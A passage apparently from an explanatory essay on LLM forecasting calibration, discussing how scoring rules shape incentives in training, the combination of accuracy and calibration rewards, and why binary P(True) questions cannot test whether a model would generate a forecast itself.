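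This score gives little incentive to try hard questions. A calibrated model that is 5% confident in its answer scores 0.0975 when it is right and -0.0025 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.0025. In general, a calibrated model with confidence q scores q² on average. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, while rewarding only accuracy made calibration worse. When they combined the two rewards, their 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration.

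The training objection to binary questions doesn't carry over directly to measurement. Lucky guesses matter in training because the model learns from each one, but they largely average out in a test. Pure guessing on 1,000 balanced true/false statements gives an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of only 1.6 points. P(True) also contains more information than a true/false answer alone, because a lucky answer at 0.51 gets a much worse Brier score than a well-founded one at 0.95.

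Even if training on binary questions did nothing for a model's open-ended forecasts, P(True) could still be a good measure of its confidence in a forecast that someone else proposed. But a binary question can't test whether the model would have thought of that forecast itself. For example, "Will Yulia Svyrydenko be confirmed as prime minister?" supplies the name that the model would have to find in the open-ended version, so a model could be well calibrated on binary questions like this one without being able to come up with her name. To measure uncertainty about the open-ended question, a researcher should have the model propose its own candidates, then judge them, and reserve some probability for a name that isn't on the list.
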